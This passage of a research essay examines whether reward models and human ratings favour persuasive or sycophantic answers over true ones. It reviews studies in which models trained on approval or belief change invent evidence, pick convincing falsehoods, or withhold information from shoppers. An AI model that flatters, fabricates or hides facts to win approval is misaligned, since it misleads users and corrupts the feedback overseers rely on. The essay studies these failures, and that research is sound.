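| **Specific facts** | Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models often preferred vague claims, unlike people | Removing facts and reasoning cut the effect from 10.9 points to 3.8 |
| **Citing sources** | More citations helped in *Search Arena* and hurt among Hou and colleagues' researchers | Associated with larger reductions in conspiracy belief |
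| **Hedging** | Reward models penalised it, while human labels varied by setting | Associated with smaller changes in political attitudes |
| **Length** | Older reward models favoured it, some newer ones penalise it | Halving it made no detectable difference |
| **Warmth** | Reddit users favoured anecdotes and encouragement over practical guidance by 10 points | Rapport and stories had no clear association |
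| **Headings and lists** | Won 19 points more often on LMArena | Not tested in these experiments |

The entry on hedging and attitudes comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compared persuasive strategies with people's change in opinion on political issues. Its result is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that assertive wording shifts people's views further. Confident wording is therefore the clearest example of a feature that both raises reward model scores and helps to persuade people, whether or not the answer is right.

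Specific facts might also have linked approval to persuasion. Movva and colleagues found that people consistently prefer direct answers, by as much as 36 points in Community Alignment, and direct answers often contain the kind of detail that changes minds. But a reward model that gives vague claims higher scores would lose some of that link, so it would reward persuasion less than the labels it was trained on do.

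### The missing experiment

None of this work measured persuasion and reward on the same messages, and no published study appears to have used an ordinary reward model to score messages whose effects on belief were already known. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 reward modelling is not such a test, because they set out to select persuasive responses.

The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could write ten responses to each of a hundred prompts and measure each response's effect on belief in a randomised experiment. They would then score every response with several reward models and, for each prompt $x$, calculate the correlation between score and effect:

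$$\rho_x = \text{Corr}\big(r(x,y),\; e(x,y)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $e$ is the average effect of response $y$ on belief. The correlation has to be computed separately for each prompt, because scores for different prompts are not comparable.

Each response would need many readers. Suppose the true effects of the ten responses have a standard deviation of 3 points, and individual readers' answers have a standard deviation of 15 after adjusting for their initial beliefs. With 25 readers per response, chance would add as much variation as the true differences between responses, and a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.35. With 100 readers per response, the measured correlation would be about 0.45. Researchers couldn't reuse the single messages from Costello and colleagues' second experiment for this, because the AI wrote a different one for each participant.

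The more informative prompts would be ordinary questions to which some responses are accurate and others are convincing but wrong. If a prompt asks for a persuasive essay, a persuasive response is also a good one, so a high correlation would prove little. Researchers would also need to record readers' initial beliefs to check whether a high-scoring response had changed readers' minds or had merely agreed with most of them.

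### Would more persuasive models make ratings uninformative?

Without that experiment, the worry that persuasive models will make human approval worthless has to rest on an argument with three premises: models can change people's beliefs, changed beliefs raise ratings, and models learn through training to raise their ratings this way.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems out-persuaded elite debaters, and a rater doesn't need a long conversation to be affected. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, a single message lowered conspiracy belief by 11.8 points, compared with 1.4 points for people who chatted about something else. However, the AI wrote that message to answer the reader's own reasons for believing the theory. A hired rater reading a response to a stranger's prompt sees an answer to the stranger's reasons, which may be quite different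 from hers. She also usually sees a competing response.

The second premise is most plausible when raters judge only correctness, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, and fails when both responses make the same claim. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' three collections, the two responses agreed with the user's claim to the same degree in 40% to 70% of pairs, so persuasion may often have little effect on which response raters prefer. If the responses conflicted in 30% of pairs, and a persuasive response won 69% of those and half of the rest, it would win only 56% overall.

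Training can turn a small advantage like this into a large change in behaviour, which is why the third premise matters most. Shapira and colleagues derive how far ideal training changes any property $g$ of a model's responses to a prompt, such as whether they agree with the user:

$$\text{change in average } g = \frac{\text{Cov}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{E\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The covariance and the average in the denominator are taken over the model's responses before training, and $\beta$ is the size of the penalty for moving away from that original model. Suppose 20% of those responses have the property and score 0.2 higher than the others. They would win only 55% of comparisons with the others, but training with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would raise their share to 65%.

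The formula also applies if $g$ is how far a response changes the rater's mind. Training then makes a model more persuasive only if, among the responses it might write to the same prompt, the more persuasive ones tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$. With a small $\beta$, the highest scores count most, so a few convincing falsehoods with exceptional scores could outweigh many with ordinary scores. If the starting model never writes convincing falsehoods, this kind of training won't produce them.

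Models can learn to persuade when they are rewarded for it. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for shifting the beliefs of a simulated listener. In one setting, the number of claims it invented per game rose from about one to more than six after 100 training steps. Rewarding approval is different from rewarding persuasion, because persuasion is only one of many causes of approval.

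The argument is strongest when a rater can't check the answer and has no firm opinion of her own. If a false response convinces her, she will approve it in good faith, however carefully she follows her instructions. Sharma and colleagues' hardest misconceptions come close to this situation. On these, Claude 2's reward model scored the convincing falsehood above an explained correction 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, even though they hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves and had no reason to feel flattered.

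The researchers then generated 4,096 responses to each prompt from a model told to be sycophantic, and used the reward model to pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, while a perfect judge would have done so only about 25% of the time. The reward model therefore often picked a sycophantic response when a truthful one was available. Still, the hardest misconceptions were those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, and the crowdworkers may have believed many of them already. If so, they were choosing responses they already agreed with rather than being persuaded by them.

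The best case against the argument is that persuasion is a hard way to earn approval. Changing a rater's mind takes evidence that works on her in particular, while agreeing with her only takes a guess at what she thinks, which the prompt often reveals. In the Viking example, the response that shifted the rater's belief still usually lost. Clear headings and a confident tone also earn approval on almost any prompt, including the many that contain no claim to believe. If agreement and presentation are easier to learn than persuasion, models will become more agreeable and better formatted before they become much more persuasive.

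Developers could weaken this defence by removing the easy ways to score well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models rely on several correlated features, so that correcting for one redirects training towards the others. Correcting for length, for example, is most likely to increase sycophancy or expressed confidence. Correcting for length, flattery and formatting together might leave convincing content as the main way to score well. That would be an improvement where the content is true, but it would bring training closer to what the argument predicts where raters can't tell whether the content is true.

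Even if all three premises hold, ratings will lose only some of their information. Suppose half of a model's answers are true, and raters approve 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. An approved answer then has a 67% chance of being true. If false answers become more convincing and raters approve 65% of them, the chance falls to 55%. If true answers also become more convincing and raters approve 95% of them, the chance is 59%. Approval carries no information about truth only when raters approve false answers as often as true ones, and even then it could indicate which answers people found clear or useful.

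How close ratings come to that point depends on whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. In the experiments on promoting and debunking conspiracy theories, requiring the AI to be accurate gave debunking a clear advantage that it lacked when the AI could invent evidence.

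## Training on belief change or on later judgement instead of immediate approval

Some researchers have deliberately built reward models that favour persuasive responses, though nobody knows yet whether ordinary reward models do too. Others still reward approval, but ask raters for it only after they have learned what happens to someone who follows the advice.

### Predicting who will change their mind

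For their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o argued for a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the participant's agreement would change. They call this change in agreement "belief change", though most of the questions were about policies and so measured attitudes.

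At each turn, the language model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model predicted would have the largest effect. This selection left the language model itself unchanged. It is a gentler method than the training used for InstructGPT because it can only select replies that the model might have written anyway.

The possible gain depends on how much the drafts differ. If their true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $s$, and the predictions correlate with the true effects at $\rho$, picking the best of 12 gains on average

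$$\text{gain} \approx 1.63\,\rho\,s$$

If the drafts' persuasive effects had a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.3 with the predicted effects, each selected reply would persuade by about half a point more than a random draft. If the drafts were nearly identical, selecting among them would gain almost nothing, even with perfect predictions.

Using a reward model to select replies added 2.3 points to a baseline effect of 7.3 for two open models from Meta's Llama family. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, it added only 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so choosing among them makes less difference. They also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this had no significant effect on persuasion.

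The Llama models made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation when the reward model chose their replies. Across the eight persuasive strategies tested, each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain, so the reward model probably also selected for more convincing claims or some other feature of the replies. Across all the conditions, though, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

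The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims were a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims.

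### How this differs from rewarding approval

Neither reward includes a term for truth. Wen and colleagues' approval-trained models got better at convincing people of wrong answers without getting more answers right, and selecting for belief change made the Llama models slightly less accurate. The two rewards differ more in how they treat agreement, because a reward for belief change gives a model little reason to agree with people who are already convinced. Suppose a user is 95% sure that goldfish forget everything within seconds. A response that agrees may please her, but it can raise her belief by 5 points at most. A response describing goldfish that remembered a feeding signal for weeks could lower it by 40 points.

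Training on belief change requires someone to decide which way people's beliefs should move. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the AI a position in each conversation, but nobody assigns one to an ordinary chatbot. If the reward counted movement in any direction, a model would get the same reward for talking a marine biologist into the goldfish myth as for talking the user out of it.

Commercial training can make a model more persuasive even without such a reward. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the reward model produced in any group of models. Its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two versions are about the same size and attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training. Training on approval may have contributed, but OpenAI's methods are not public,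 so it's unclear which part of the training was responsible.

### Training against a simulated listener

Collecting tens of thousands of human conversations is expensive, so other researchers use a language model as the listener. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained small models to argue for controversial claims to another model instructed to start out opposed. The listener rated its agreement with each claim and with its opposite, because language models sometimes agree with both. The reward was the change in a score that combined the two ratings. One of the trained persuaders moved three listener models by an average of 17.5 points out of 100, compared with 12.5 for the much larger GPT-4o.

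There are several reasons to doubt that people would adopt beliefs in response to these arguments as the simulated listeners did. One is that the simulated listeners respond differently from each other. Han and colleagues also trained a simpler version of that persuader, which didn't predict the listener's objections. Training raised its average effect on the listener it practised with from 8.4 points to 14.7, but lowered its effect on Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, from 21.5 to 16.2. A second persuader, built from a different model, improved with all three listeners. Training with one listener can therefore make a persuader more effective with others, but it can also teach the persuader methods that work only on that listener.

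Some simulated listeners are also far easier to persuade than people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey, with one model as the prosecutor and another as a juror. The more sceptical of its two jurors began with a 10% belief that the defendant should be convicted. Training enabled the prosecutor to raise this by 86 points on average. The commercial models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments shifted people's views by about 10 points. Part of the gap must come from the task, since a juror should respond to a prosecutor's evidence, while most people already have reasons for their political views.

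Invented evidence and honest logical arguments were both associated with larger shifts in the simulated juror's belief, even after the researchers allowed for differences between cases. The reward did not distinguish between them. Hackenburg and colleagues found no such advantage for false claims among people. If simulated listeners are easier to fool with invented evidence, training with them will teach models to fabricate more than training with people would. In the courtroom experiments, the best balance between persuasion and honesty came from adding penalties for dishonest tactics to the reward, along with guidance on acceptable ones.

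The questions researchers ask the listener also matter. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a model to persuade simulated people in settings such as hospitals and workplaces. After each reply, the listener answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. The reward included the change in the listener's answers. The first two questions are closer to measuring approval, because they ask for an opinion of the persuader. The third asks the listener to report its own change of mind, and Graham and Coppock found that people do this badly. None of the three asks how likely a claim is to be true.

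The listener's answers also did not reliably predict its decisions. It fully accepted 19.2% of proposals when Liu and colleagues rewarded only changes in its answers, and 52.5% when they also rewarded acceptance and good strategy. When they doubled the weight on the answers in another run, the listener ended up answering about as favourably as before but accepted only 30% of proposals.

Human checks of these listeners have been limited. Han and colleagues had experts guess the listener's final attitude from transcripts of 100 conversations, and they were right 78% of the time. This does not show that the same arguments would have persuaded the experts themselves. Liu and colleagues tested no human listeners and say that transfer to people is an open question.

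A better check would give people and simulated listeners the same arguments and compare how far each moved. Some of the data for this now exists. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured people's beliefs before and after conversations with an AI that sometimes had a hidden incentive, and offers the results as a benchmark for predicting human belief change. The average shift was 15.7 points in either direction, so careless answers would add to it. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares simulated listeners with a human sample of 84. Its human persuaders had a similar reward to the models and earned $1 for every 20 points they moved their partner, up to $5.

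*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains simulated listeners to update their beliefs the way mathematical models of human reasoning predict people would. Such a listener might give too little weight to new evidence, as people often do. If the mathematical model is unrealistic, the simulated listener will be too.

### Asking again after the consequences

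Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, kept approval as the reward but changed when they asked for it. They argue that a rating given straight after a conversation depends on what the rater expects to happen next, and that the response itself can distort this expectation. If $y$ is the response, $s$ a possible state of the world and $U$ the value to the rater of what she does after reading $y$, a simplified version of their argument is

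$$V_{\text{now}}(y) = \sum_s b(s \mid y)\,U(s,y), \qquad V_{\text{later}}(y) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,y)$$

Here $b(s \mid y)$ is what she believes after reading the response, and $P(s)$ is the probability of each state according to a source that the response can't influence.

Suppose a hiker asks whether a jacket is waterproof, and it isn't. Staying dry is worth 1 to her, getting soaked is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. One response falsely says the jacket is waterproof. She becomes 90% sure of this and buys it, expecting a value of 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. After an honest response, she would have bought nothing. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she would prefer the false response to the honest one 69% of the time if asked in the shop, but only 27% of the time if asked after walking home in the rain. She tends to prefer the false response in the shop only because she believes it.

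Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, such as televisions, but the shopper could not and had to ask. In the standard version, a rater compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In the hindsight version, the shopper decided what to buy and learned whether it had the feature they needed before the rater compared the conversations. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper and the rater, simulated the outcomes, and produced 10,000 comparisons for training each chatbot.

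The researchers scored each shopper's choice for "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. After training on immediate feedback, one chatbot's average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its shoppers' true utility averaged −0.71. After training on hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41 and the true utility was 0.18.

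Two hundred people then each used one of two chatbots based on a newer model. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Those who bought something also said whether they would keep or return it.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
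| **Rating after learning the outcome** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **True utility** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret rate** | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have thought the two chatbots were equally good. For the first chatbot, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. Nobody asked participants what they believed about the products, but their purchases suggest that many believed false claims.

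The simulated rater in this study was better validated against people than the simulated listeners were. In a separate test, 30 people did the same task in each of ten scenarios. The model's choice of store matched the majority's every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios are a small sample, and agreement about which store gave better service doesn't show that the model would change its beliefs as people do. Participants also weren't spending their own money or receiving a television, so their regret may have been milder or less common than a real buyer's.

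The larger problem is that hindsight feedback reflects only what the rater finds out. In one test, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The shopper bought the $950 model and would have no reason to complain, because it met the requirement. The true utility of that choice was 0.81 rather than 1. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of their method, which can still reward a model for withholding information. They also tried telling the rater about all three products, which removes this incentive, but few real customers learn that much.

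Many beliefs are never tested this way. Someone who reads that Vikings wore horned helmets will probably never find out that they didn't, and a voter who changes her mind about a tax may never learn whether the argument that persuaded her was sound. For such topics, a later rating could still help if someone first gave the rater the answer from a reliable source.

### Recording approval and belief in the same task

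A rating task could record belief directly, alongside approval. Hackenburg and colleagues' questionnaire comes close. Participants answered three questions about a political issue and explained their view before talking with the AI. Afterwards, they answered the same questions again, explained any change and then rated the conversation.

Preference labels need a different layout, because a rater who sees two responses side by side has only one change of mind, which could be due to either of them. One solution is to show the responses one at a time. For the goldfish question, the rater would first say how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that goldfish forget everything within seconds. She would then read one response, chosen at random, and answer the question again. Finally she would read the other response and say which was better. A control group would read something unrelated before answering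 the second time. Each addition has a price:

| Addition | What it costs | What it might distort |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief before reading** | Someone has to find the main claim and write a neutral question for every prompt | The rater may read that claim more critically, or stick to her first answer to seem consistent |
| **Belief after one response** | The responses can't appear together, and control participants provide no label at that point | She may guess the purpose and report a change to be helpful |
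| **A separate question about quality** | A few seconds, since most developers already ask one | Having just said that she doubts the claim, she may mark the response down |
| **Belief a month later** | A second payment, and some raters won't come back | She may have looked up the answer because the task made her curious |

The biggest practical difficulty is probably the number of people needed. A single rater can produce a usable preference label, but one person's belief change is weak evidence about a response. If answers vary with a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for initial beliefs, a comparison of 50 readers with 50 controls still has a standard error of 3 points. Training a reward model takes fewer people per response. Hackenburg and colleagues' model learned from individual belief changes, and although most were noisy, the noise partly averaged out over thousands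 of conversations. A developer who wanted to know whether one particular response misled people would still need the hundred participants.

Belief change is also harder to measure when a response makes many claims. A question about goldfish memory would not measure what the rater learned about tank size from the same response, and asking about ten claims would make the task like an exam.

The belief questions could also change the preference labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that question wording and rater training can both affect raters' preferences. In the Viking example, the rater chose the response she agreed with 69% of the time. If questions about the helmets made her care twice as much about accuracy, she would choose it 83% of the time. The developer's labels would then differ from ordinary ones, and the developer might wrongly conclude that belief usually matters this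 much.

Developers can measure this distortion by giving the belief questions to a random half of the raters and comparing the two halves' labels. With 200 raters in each half, a difference as large as 69% versus 83% would be easy to detect. Developers can also ask the quality question before the second belief question for some raters and after it for others. If approval and belief change correlate more strongly in one order, the order is creating some of the correlation.

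Recording belief change doesn't commit a developer to rewarding it. For factual questions, one option is to reward only movement towards the truth. If $t$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and the rater's belief goes from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the improvement is

$$(p_0 - t)^2 - (p_1 - t)^2$$

The goldfish claim is false, so a response that lowers a rater's belief in it from 80% to 30% scores 0.64 − 0.09, or 0.55. One that raises her belief to 90% scores −0.17, even if she enjoyed reading it. Scoring responses this way requires knowing whether the claim is true, and a developer who knows that could check the response directly. But measuring what readers believed afterwards would also reveal when a response had misled them with accurate facts, as the AI instructed to be accurate sometimes did in the conspiracy experiments.

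The formula cannot be applied to questions of value, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, because they have no correct $t$. A reward for belief change on such questions would have to favour one side. Developers could still use the belief record to find responses that move many readers towards one side when the user only asked for a summary of the arguments.
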